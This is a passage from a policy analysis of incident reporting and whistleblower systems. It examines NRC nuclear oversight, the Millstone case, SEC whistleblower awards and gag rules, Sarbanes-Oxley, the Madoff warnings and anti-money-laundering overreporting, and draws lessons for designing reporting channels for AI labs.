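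Recent proposals differ most on who should hold the reports. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) calls for a voluntary federal hub modelled partly on ASRS. Its form would accept a lot of information but require very little, and reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would probably place such a hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, sceptics warn that broad reporting mandates would raise compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. A voluntary hub would avoid much of the compliance cost, but companies would still worry about lawsuits unless Congress kept their reports out of court.

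Industry has proposed its own version, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the coalition behind it has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the August 2026 draft would have members report an incident to the exchange within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days, subject to security concerns.

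Accascina supports the idea but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments would only observe. He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, so that developers outside the coalition can learn from them. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* adds that SAFE offers reporters no immunity. Without a NASA equivalent or immunity, members could share technical faults that embarrass nobody and keep quiet about the rest.

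The White House is designing another reporting channel. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned Emil Michael, a senior War Department official, to work out how. If the officials who receive these reports can also punish the companies that send them, the officials may face the same distrust the FAA did in 1975.

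## Nuclear power: protected workers and petitions from anyone

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, receives safety reports and punishes the companies they concern. In aviation, separate bodies do these two jobs because pilots mostly report their own mistakes. Nuclear workers often report their employer, so they need a regulator that can act against the employer and a law that protects their jobs.

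### What happens to an allegation

The NRC uses the word "allegation" for any unproven claim that something is improper or inadequate in the activities it regulates. Anyone may make one, although the NRC (2017) encourages workers to go to their own managers first. According to ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment*, workers can tell any NRC employee, including an inspector at the plant, or call a hotline. The NRC advises people who write in to mark the letter for the allegation programme, which helps keep it from becoming public.

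People can report anonymously, but the NRC prefers to have a name so that it can ask them questions and send them its findings, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program*. It protects their identities and can also sign a formal confidentiality agreement. Retaliation cases are an exception, for the same reason that OSHA doesn't accept them anonymously.

A board of NRC managers and specialists then meets, usually within 30 days, to decide how serious each concern is and what to do about it. The board can send inspectors, hand a suspected deliberate violation to investigators, or ask the plant to investigate and reply. Asking the plant takes the least NRC time, but it warns the company. In 2009 the watchdog group POGO objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to plants and wanted the NRC to refer as few as possible. Under NRC guidance,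 staff should not refer an allegation if doing so would expose the person who made it, or if the accused managers would investigate it.

The NRC aims to finish its evaluation within six months and then tells the reporter what it concluded. If it needs longer, it sends an update. These replies matter because in Beri and Baker's 30 cases, among the most common deterrents to reporting was doubt that anyone would act.

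### How many allegations, and how many hold up

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report, Calendar Year 2024*. The report's tables for individual sites add up to roughly 180 allegations from onsite sources in 2024, or about 70% of the total. These sources are current and former employees, contractors, and anonymous reporters, whom the NRC assumes to be onsite. The true share is probably a little higher, because the tables leave out most of the smaller companies that handle nuclear material.

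The NRC leaves those companies out partly because an employer with few workers could more easily identify who had reported. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it published the number of reports about each lab's safety team.

The NRC substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024. Over five years, it substantiated about 22% of individual concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material. The rest were not necessarily false; one anonymous claim about the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, for example, was too vague to evaluate. The NRC can also tolerate a low substantiation rate because it gets about five allegations a week and can read them all.

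Companies themselves submitted 48% of the allegations of deliberate or careless rule-breaking, often after investigating their own staff.

### Compensation for the worker, a fine for the plant

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who report safety concerns to their employer or the NRC, or who refuse to break the rules. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, where OSHA investigates. The burden of proof is the same as under the aviation law. The department can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages and compensation. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within a year, the worker can sue in federal court.

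The NRC can't order any of that. Its own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids the same retaliation but lets the NRC act only against the wrongdoer, by fining a plant or contractor or, in principle, suspending a licence. The rule also bars any agreement, including a settlement, that would stop an employee from giving the NRC safety information. Ganz and Koch want a similar rule to override such agreements for AI employees.

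The division between the NRC and the Labor Department helps safety, because the NRC can punish a plant even if the worker has settled privately with the plant or missed that department's deadline. But a worker who tells only the NRC may wait months for an investigation and then learn that the NRC can't get their job back.

Workers who report retaliation rarely win quickly. Only 41% of the retaliation concerns about reactors in 2024 included the basic facts the NRC requires before investigating, such as evidence that the manager responsible knew about the worker's report. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 concerns, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that retaliation investigations increased in fiscal year 2025 but stayed well below pre-pandemic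 levels.

The NRC also offers mediation before it investigates. In 2024 it made 18 offers, and the parties accepted eight. Historically, about half of mediated cases settle. A settlement can compensate the worker much sooner, but the NRC then drops its investigation, so colleagues never learn whether the plant broke the rule.

### Petitions for enforcement

The reporter has little control over an allegation once the NRC has it. Someone who wants a public answer can instead file a petition under section 2.206 of the NRC's rules, which lets anyone ask the agency to take enforcement action, such as changing or revoking a licence. Petitioners must provide facts that support the request, but they don't have to show that the outcome affects them, as people who want to take part in a licensing hearing do.

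An NRC board screens the petition and offers to meet the petitioner. If the board recommends accepting it, the director of the relevant office studies the evidence and issues a written decision. The NRC aims to issue a proposed decision within 120 days of acknowledging the petition and a final one within 45 days after a comment period.

In *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, Ginsberg (2018) counted 412 petitions since 1975. The NRC granted 95 (23%) at least in part and denied 266 (65%). In the other 51 cases (12%), it denied the petition but took some action that addressed the problem. Ginsberg, then general counsel of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, concluded that the process worked because 35% of petitions led to action.

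The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that none of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 had led to an order, the formal remedy that petitioners can request. This is compatible with the 35% figure, because the NRC often does something milder than the petitioner wanted. Ginsberg reasonably argues that orders are the wrong measure of success. But 35% probably overstates what petitions achieve because, as Ginsberg also says, they often duplicate work that NRC staff have already begun.

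Petitioners told the auditors that the process was biased, because the staff who judge a petition may have made the decision it challenges. The auditors didn't establish bias, but found that the criteria for rejecting petitions were unclear and that the NRC had never carried out the periodic reviews it had promised. Everyone has the right to an answer, but it need not come from someone independent, and petitioners can't easily get a second opinion. The commissioners may review a director's decision, but federal courts have generally declined to reconsider a refusal to take enforcement action.

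Anyone can petition the NRC, but it received only about ten petitions a year. Some staff said they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. Even if five people each spent 150 hours on every petition, the total would be 7,500 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs. The requirement for facts probably keeps the number down, and the low chance of success may too. An AI regulator couldn't count on receiving so few, because AI products have far more users than the NRC has petitioners.

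### Compulsory reports and inspectors who can check them

Plants must also report certain events themselves. The long-standing rules, 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73, set shorter deadlines for more urgent events.

| Deadline | Examples of what the plant reports |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Any declared emergency, from an "unusual event" up to a "general emergency" |
| 4 hours | An unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor, or a shutdown that the licence requires |
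| 8 hours | Serious damage to a safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
| 60 days | A written account of the causes, for most of these events and some less urgent ones |

For a declared emergency, the plant must alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes, before it calls the NRC. The eight-hour category includes near misses, since a fault in a safety system counts even if nobody needed the system at the time. A plant can withdraw a notification if later analysis shows that the event didn't qualify, so it can report before it is certain, much as a worker can under the reasonable belief standard. The NRC is rewriting many of its reactor rules under a May 2025 executive order, so the details may change.

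The NRC can check a worker's report without relying on the plant's account because it keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They have offices on site, can enter much as employees do, and may arrive without warning. If a worker says that a pump failed a test in March, an inspector can read the test record and look at the pump the same day. By the reasoning in Lupia and McCubbins's model, this quick check makes an honest report more useful and a lie riskier.

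Inspectors also find problems that nobody has reported. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC employee told CNN. But the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegation Process* says the agency can inspect only a fraction of the activities it licenses, which is one reason it encourages workers to come forward.

A former OpenAI employee has called for nuclear-style safeguards on AI. Resident inspectors would be among the more useful to copy, but they would need access to a lab's test logs and enough expertise to interpret them.

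### Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed that crews refuelling Unit 1 at the company's Millstone plant in Connecticut moved all the fuel from the reactor into a storage pool. The plant's safety analysis assumed that they would normally move about a third. The fuel was also supposed to cool for 250 hours before crews moved it, but *Time* magazine later reported that they had sometimes waited only 65. This saved about two weeks per refuelling, worth roughly $7 million to the company, because replacement electricity cost around $500,000 a day.

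Galatis worried that the pool's cooling system would be inadequate if something failed. His managers disputed that there was a problem for about two years. When he went to the NRC in 1994, he learned that its staff had known about the practice for years. In August 1995 he and a campaign group, We the People, filed a 2.206 petition asking the NRC to suspend the unit's licence.

Galatis said the company retaliated by harassing him and marking down his performance. He had some reason to expect this, because Paul Blanch, another engineer at Northeast Utilities, had reported faulty instruments a few years earlier, and in 1993 the NRC fined the company $100,000 for harassing Blanch.

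Millstone had resident inspectors throughout, yet the NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known that Unit 1 was unloading all its fuel but hadn't realised that this conflicted with the plant's licensing documents. Inspectors may watch a violation for years without recognising it, but they can check a report quickly once somebody tells them what to look for.

The practice may not have been very dangerous, since the NRC amended the licence in November 1995 to allow it under certain conditions. But the report led the NRC to check whether Millstone was following the rest of its licence, and it found many more problems. *Time* put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut. An NRC review group concluded that managers had been intolerant of dissent for years. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent body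 to oversee how it treated employees' concerns.

Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted. In 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million, a record at the time. That was less than a third of what one early refuelling had saved, so fines of that size would have done little to deter the company. In 1999 Northeast Utilities agreed to pay $10 million after pleading guilty to federal crimes that included giving the NRC false information about operators' training. The long shutdown cost the company far more than the fines, over $1 billion in repairs and replacement power by common estimates.

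Millstone also shows why a regulator might want to protect people even when the specific danger they report turns out to be less serious than they feared. If the NRC had asked only whether the storage pool was likely to boil, it could have closed the case and missed the other problems.

### Finding out whether staff are afraid

In May 1996, while Millstone was shut, the NRC published a policy statement on the "safety conscious work environment", one in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. When the NRC concludes that a workplace is the opposite, or "chilled", and needs to change, it typically sends a "chilling effect letter" to make sure the company is dealing with the problem.

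The NRC decides which plants to examine by comparing the number of onsite allegations at each with the national median, allowing for workforce size. The median in 2024 was three. St. Lucie in Florida, with 20 allegations, and Quad Cities, with 11, stood out.

At St. Lucie, an inspection team interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that the workers felt free to raise concerns. A specialist also led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, the source of most of the complaints about a chilled environment. Those interviews found that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their superiors. Without the complaints, the NRC might have relied on the 12 interviews and missed the problem.

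At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged the environment adequate. A high number of allegations can therefore mean either that employees are afraid of their managers or that they are willing to report. The NRC treats the number as a reason to investigate, which seems right.

The NRC sent no chilling effect letters in 2024, despite what it found at St. Lucie. It used follow-up inspections instead, and one in March 2025 found no new problems with the safety culture. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that allegations about St. Lucie from all sources outside the agency fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025. The inspection is better evidence of improvement, because allegations could also fall if people had given up on reporting.

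### Fewer inspections from 2026

In February 2026 King, the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed cutting routine inspections at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year, while keeping the resident inspectors (King 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). The commissioners approved the proposal in March and cut engineering inspections further than King had asked, to once every three years instead of once a year (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

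King's case is based on the industry's record. Emergency shutdowns have fallen by about half since the early 2000s, and events that could have led to a serious accident by about 60%. But the proposal also lists drawbacks. Inspectors might miss hidden defects and take longer to notice early signs of declining safety at a plant.

The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a problem in a public inspection report. A fault that might make equipment less reliable, but has had no effect yet, will now generally count as minor. This will spare inspectors some paperwork, but most of these small warnings will no longer be on the public record. At least one NRC official formally objected to the new threshold, and the agency did not publish the objection.

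Another change resembles aviation's leniency towards pilots. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a problem of low to moderate significance will no longer count towards stricter oversight if the plant finds it first. The NRC wants to encourage plants to look for such problems. As in aviation, the incentive is stronger when the regulator might otherwise find the problem, so cutting inspections weakens it.

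A 2026 reorganisation plan moves the NRC's enforcement and allegations staff from the Office of Enforcement into two other offices. The NRC expects them to work more closely with inspectors but accepts that it may lose some of the efficiency of a central office.

The change most likely to affect whistleblowers is to the team inspections that examine how plants find and fix their own problems. These inspections also covered whether employees felt free to speak. King wanted to fold them into the resident inspectors' work, noting that none of the 12 more serious findings made under this procedure in ten years had come from the team visits. The commissioners kept the visits but made them every three years instead of every two and cut the team from four people to two. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, the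 commissioners also reduced the scope of the visits from four areas to one.

Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), in force since September, inspectors "may" check each year whether employees can speak freely, but they don't have to. One warning sign is a sharp rise in allegations. A rise in allegations would still flag a plant like St. Lucie, where workers distrusted their managers but were willing to call the NRC, but relying on it could miss a plant where workers were afraid to call anyone.

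## Finance: rewards, gag rules and too many reports

The NRC can punish a plant for retaliating, but it doesn't pay anyone to report. The SEC, which polices US investment markets, pays people to report. Other financial regulators require banks to report suspicious customers, and the results show that such a duty can produce more reports than anyone can use.

### Paying for tips

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Any individual can report a possible breach of securities law, even if they don't work for the company they accuse. The rules accept "independent analysis", so an outsider who works out from a company's published accounts that it must be lying can earn an award.

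To qualify for an SEC award, a person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). One whistleblower in 2025 had identified witnesses, explained complicated transactions and saved the staff a lot of time, but received no award because the SEC had collected no money in the case.

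Within that range, the SEC pays more to whistleblowers who provide important information, continue to help, or used the company's own reporting system. It pays less to those who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. In fiscal year 2025 it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay. The reductions for delay discourage people from waiting until they are nearly certain.

Auditors, directors and compliance staff face stricter conditions. They generally have to raise a problem inside the company and wait 120 days before they can earn an award, unless they have reason to think that investors face serious harm or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The rule stops people from collecting a reward for work the company already pays them to do. The same rule for AI would impose this wait on many of the safety researchers and testers who are likely to notice a danger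 first.

Anyone who wants both anonymity and an award must file with the SEC through a lawyer. The lawyer verifies the client's identity and keeps the signed form, and the SEC doesn't learn the client's name until it is ready to pay. Until then, SEC staff can send questions through the lawyer. These lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they have a reason to turn away weak cases.

Whistleblowers who want an award declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge and belief. An honest mistake is therefore not an offence, but a whistleblower who deliberately lies can be prosecuted and lose any award. Filing is otherwise free. The arrangement that did best in the earlier example of 1,000 situations was similar. People could file easily, and the regulator punished only lies.

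### Twelve thousand tips from two people

The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). That was up from 48 awards worth about $60 million in 2025, but the dollar total was lower than in 2024, when 47 people shared more than $255 million according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

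These totals are large, but most people who file receive nothing. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people filed roughly 12,000 of them. Even the $158 million paid in 2026 comes to only about $10,500 for each of the remaining 15,000 or so tips. This is a rough guide, because the awards relate to tips from earlier years. An engineer with a strong case could expect much more, but might also risk losing shares worth several hundred thousand dollars a year.

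Awards may soon shrink, because they are a percentage of what the SEC collects. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal year 2026 (SEC, 2026), compared with about $2.7 billion the year before. The earlier figure is the narrower count in Orrick (2026), which excludes one very large Ponzi case and money that defendants had already paid elsewhere.

The two frequent filers sent more than 14,000 tips in 2024, about 56% of that year's total. Their tips distort the trend as well as the total. Between 2024 and 2025, the total rose by only 8%, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third.

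Two people who send 33 tips a day between them can't have looked into each matter carefully. An SEC employee who spent ten minutes on each of the 12,000 tips would need a full working year to get through them. The agency's headcount fell by 17% over the same period (Outten & Golden, 2026), while tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds reached a record 53,753.

The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, for example by demanding a share of a penalty in a case that their tip had nothing to do with. Frivolous tips don't count towards the three. The SEC barred five people in 2025.

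An AI regulator could deal with frequent filers without making filing harder for everyone else by grouping each person's tips and reading a sample before deciding how much time to spend on the rest. This requires knowing which tips come from the same person, so confidential reports are easier to manage than fully anonymous ones. A numbered account that hides the filer's name would also work, provided people couldn't open new accounts at will.

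### Do rewards attract good tips?

The experiments described earlier found that money usually made people more willing to report, but couldn't show whether it also encouraged lies. Several studies of real cases provide evidence on both questions.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. No single group revealed most of the frauds, and auditors and the SEC each revealed fewer than employees or the media, who had no duty to find fraud.

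One study of rewards compared health care with other industries. Because the US government buys so much health care, employees who discover fraud in that industry can often earn a reward through a *qui tam* suit. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. The study found no sign that the prospect of money led to more frivolous cases.

Hospitals and drug companies also differ from other businesses in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The sample also includes only detected frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three researchers, estimates that about two thirds of frauds go undetected. The estimate is based on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its former clients came under unusual scrutiny and more of their old frauds emerged.

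*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used appeal court decisions that had made *qui tam* suits more rewarding in some parts of the United States, rather than comparing industries. People in those areas filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with worthless claims, both shares should have fallen.

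Rewards also seem to deter fraud. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) examines the companies that the new rewards affected most. Some states already paid people who exposed frauds against state pension funds, so companies in which those funds had invested served as a comparison group. Accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at the most affected companies, relative to that group.

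The evidence therefore favours rewards for reporting financial fraud, and gives little support to the fear that rewards attract mostly useless reports. But in all these programmes the reward is a share of the money the government recovers. A lab that trains a dangerous model without breaking a law pays no penalty, so there would be nothing to share. An AI programme would need a separate fund and some way to value a warning about harm that never happened.

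Companies can also use money to discourage reports. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that firms granted ordinary employees more stock options while misstating their accounts. Among those firms, the ones that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Employees whose options will lose value if the misreporting is exposed have a reason to keep quiet, and so do AI lab staff with large equity holdings.

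Reports that stay inside the company can be useful too. Stubben and Welch studied more than a million reports that employees had made through internal hotlines run by one large provider. In a 2018 summary, they estimated that a company with heavy hotline use (one standard deviation above the average, or heavier than at about five in six companies) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

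The hotline may not have caused the difference, because well-run companies probably have both trusting employees and fewer lawsuits. Still, the result, like the NRC's findings at Quad Cities, is a reason not to treat a large number of reports as evidence of a bad company.

### When the gag itself is illegal

A reward does little to encourage someone who thinks a contract forbids them to claim it. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, therefore prohibits any action that impedes a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

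The SEC can penalize a company for obstructing whistleblowers without showing that anyone kept quiet as a result. In its first such case, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced.

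Under Rule 21F-17, one employee with a copy of the contract can give the SEC most of what it needs, and the contract is very easy to check, unlike a forecast about an AI model. A rule that required a silenced victim would rarely apply, because people who obey a gag don't come forward.

Later penalties were larger. In 2023 the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had withheld deferred pay from departing employees until they stated that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. JPMorgan's securities business paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements that barred clients from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that paid $225,000 in 2023 because its severance agreements made employees give up any whistleblower award.

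Whistleblowers relied on this rule when they complained to the SEC in 2024 about OpenAI's employment agreements. But it protects only communication with the SEC, and only about securities law. The rule may cover an engineer who tells the SEC that a lab misled investors about a model's safety, but it doesn't cover one who tells another agency that the model is dangerous. Employees can't sue under the rule themselves, so its effect depends on how willing the SEC is to enforce it.

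A rule like this is among the easiest parts of financial regulation to apply to AI. It makes true reports safer without rewarding false ones, and it affects only one clause in an honest company's contracts. Companies can still protect trade secrets from rivals and journalists.

### Protection that failed on definitions

The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act shows how much its wording can weaken a whistleblower law. Congress passed it in 2002, after employees at Enron and WorldCom had raised concerns about false accounts. It forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Employees can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

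An employee who suffers retaliation first complains to OSHA, as aviation and nuclear workers do. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the first three years of decisions. Employees won only 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge.

Some of those complaints were surely weak, but Moberly found that many failed on legal points before anyone seriously examined what the employer had done. Officials and judges often decided that the law didn't cover the employee, for instance because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Other employees had missed the deadline, then only 90 days, or had reported a kind of misconduct the statute didn't list. In 2010 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and made clear that the law covered most subsidiaries.

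The Supreme Court then settled three further questions:

| Case | Who sued | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) | Two employees of private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds | Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's private contractors |
| *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) | A manager dismissed after he had reported concerns only inside his company | Dodd-Frank's separate remedy for retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC |
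| *Murray v. UBS* (2024) | An analyst dismissed after he complained of pressure to change his research | Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate |

*Lawson* mattered because mutual funds usually have no employees. If the law had covered only the funds' own staff, it would have protected nobody who could see what happened inside them. AI labs use many contractors to test and train their models, and a law that mentioned only "employees" could likewise leave those contractors unprotected.

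The decision in *Digital Realty* followed from Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower as someone who informs the SEC. Dodd-Frank offers double back pay and a much longer deadline than Sarbanes-Oxley, but employees who speak to a manager first, as most do, qualify for neither until they also contact the SEC. A careful lawyer would now advise them to tell the SEC at the same time, which gives the company less chance to correct a mistake by itself.

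Trevor Murray's case concerned the burden of proof. He wrote reports on mortgage-backed securities at UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that they reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to make the reports more favourable. UBS dismissed him in 2012, and a jury later awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

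The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Congress had borrowed the burden of proof from aviation law, so Murray had to show only that his complaint contributed to the dismissal. UBS then had to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. This division makes sense because the employer knows why it dismissed someone and holds most of the documents, while the employee can usually prove little more than the order of events.

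Even so, the appeals court threw out the verdict again in 2025 because of another phrase in the judge's instructions, and ordered a new trial. By then, 13 years had passed since Murray lost his job. An engineer deciding whether to report has to consider the risk of a similar delay, even under a law whose test favours employees.

### An outsider whom nobody checked

These laws would have made little difference to Harry Markopolos, a Boston investment professional who repeatedly warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff. He needed someone at the SEC to check his work and, as an outsider, had no need for protection from an employer.

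Markopolos's firm had asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns, and he soon concluded that nobody could produce them honestly. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and limit the risk with options, but his results barely moved when the stock market fell. The strategy would also have needed more options than existed on the exchange where he supposedly traded.

Markopolos first wrote to the SEC in 2000. In 2005 he sent a longer memo, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud*, in which he listed about 30 warning signs and judged it highly likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. Madoff carried on until December 2008, when he confessed to his sons as the money ran out. By then, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

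The SEC's inspector general reviewed the failure in 2009. The agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out two investigations and three examinations, but it never verified his trades with an independent party. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. He expected them to look and discover the fraud, but they didn't.

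The staff had doubted Markopolos partly because he was neither an employee of Madoff nor one of his investors. He was also a competitor, and some thought he wanted a bounty. These are sensible reasons not to take a person's word. He had also given up little to write to the SEC, so his willingness to do so was weak evidence for his claims. But the claims were specific enough for a regulator to test with a few phone calls, so his motives hardly mattered.

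The SEC did investigate Madoff, but its staff mostly lacked experience with this type of fraud and spent their time looking for inconsistencies in his own account of his business. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it responded to a detailed warning about a model by asking the lab to explain, without rerunning the test or reading the original logs.

### Why heavy fines can ruin reports

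The SEC chose to investigate Madoff but did it badly. Anti-money-laundering agencies have a different problem. The law requires banks to report suspicious transactions to them, and banks can respond by reporting far too many.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this. A bank can pay to examine its customers' transactions, which gives it an uncertain clue about each one, and then decides whether to report it. The authority sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the clue, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

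To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transactions are money laundering and that the bank's clue is right 90% of the time. The bank will find 180 transactions suspicious, of which 90 are laundering and 90 are innocent. If it reports those 180 and the authority has time to investigate 100 of them, the authority will catch about 50 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000, the authority has to choose 100 more or less at random and will catch about 10, the same number as it would with no reports.

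The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose examining a transaction costs $10, filing a report costs $50, and the authority uncovers 5% of the laundering that banks fail to report.

- *The smallest fine that works.* Examining 1,000 transactions and reporting the suspicious ones costs the bank 1,000 × $10 + 180 × $50 = $19,000. By doing so, it reports 90 cases of laundering, of which the authority would otherwise have uncovered 4.5. The bank will bother only if 4.5 fines cost more than $19,000, so each must be at least about $4,200.
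- *The largest fine that works.* Reporting the other 820 transactions as well would cost $41,000. Only ten of them are laundering, and the authority would uncover half a case on average. The bank will report them all once half a fine exceeds $41,000, so the fine must stay below $82,000.

Between those limits, the bank reports what it finds suspicious and nothing else. Takáts calls the result an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls if rates rise too far. As fines increase, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they started. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because banks have spent money on reports that help nobody.

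The limits move when other things change:

| Situation | Smallest fine that works | Largest fine that works |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $4,200 | $82,000 |
| Authority uncovers 20% of unreported laundering | $1,100 | $20,500 |
| Authority uncovers 0.5% of unreported laundering | $42,000 | $820,000 |
| Filing a report costs $1 | None | None |

The second row explains Takáts's most surprising conclusion, that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. When a crime matters more, the authority investigates harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to face a fine. A $50,000 fine that worked well before now pushes the bank into reporting everything. (In the full model, the authority chooses how hard to investigate, while the table simply assumes different results.)

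In the last row, no fine works because reports cost the bank so little that any fine large enough to make it examine its customers also makes it report all of them. Takáts proposes charging the bank a fee for each report. The authority could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee discourages weak reports without becoming a tax.

A filing fee makes some sense for banks, but that doesn't weaken the case for making reports easy for engineers to file. A bank has a legal duty to report and can be fined for staying silent, so its compliance department has a reason to protect it by filing one more form. An engineer who says nothing faces no fine, and fear already discourages reports that would be worth having, so charging engineers a fee would make no sense.

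### Did banks really cry wolf?

Takáts looked for the pattern in US figures. The Treasury's financial crime office began fining banks for unfiled reports in 2002, and its fines grew from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 the office complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported customers whether or not they suspected them.

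The complaint is good evidence that banks filed some reports to protect themselves. The fall in prosecutions is weaker evidence. It began before the largest fines, although courts and other agencies had been raising penalties since 1996. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of money laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed about the same.

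*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them. The paper compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at similar banks that weren't inspected, and found that an inspection increased reports by about 18%. The effect came mainly from inspections that led to action against the bank, from a warning letter to a request for a fine.

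Italian officials score each report for risk, so Gara and colleagues could check whether the additional reports were any good. They conclude that high-risk reports increased as well as low-risk ones, contrary to the fear that banks would just file more needless reports. In their simple averages, however, high-risk reports rose from 12 to 19 per inspected bank each quarter while low-risk ones rose from about 10 to 21, so the high-risk share fell from 55% to 47%. A few very large banks dominate those averages, which also don't adjust for other changes over time. The researchers worked for the two institutions that carry out the inspections, so they had some interest in finding that inspections work.

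*Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same country. It studies Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, after a reform meant to make banks rely less on fixed criteria and more on their own judgement of risk. It concludes that bankers began to report on weaker evidence and probably made more false reports, while missing fewer real cases.

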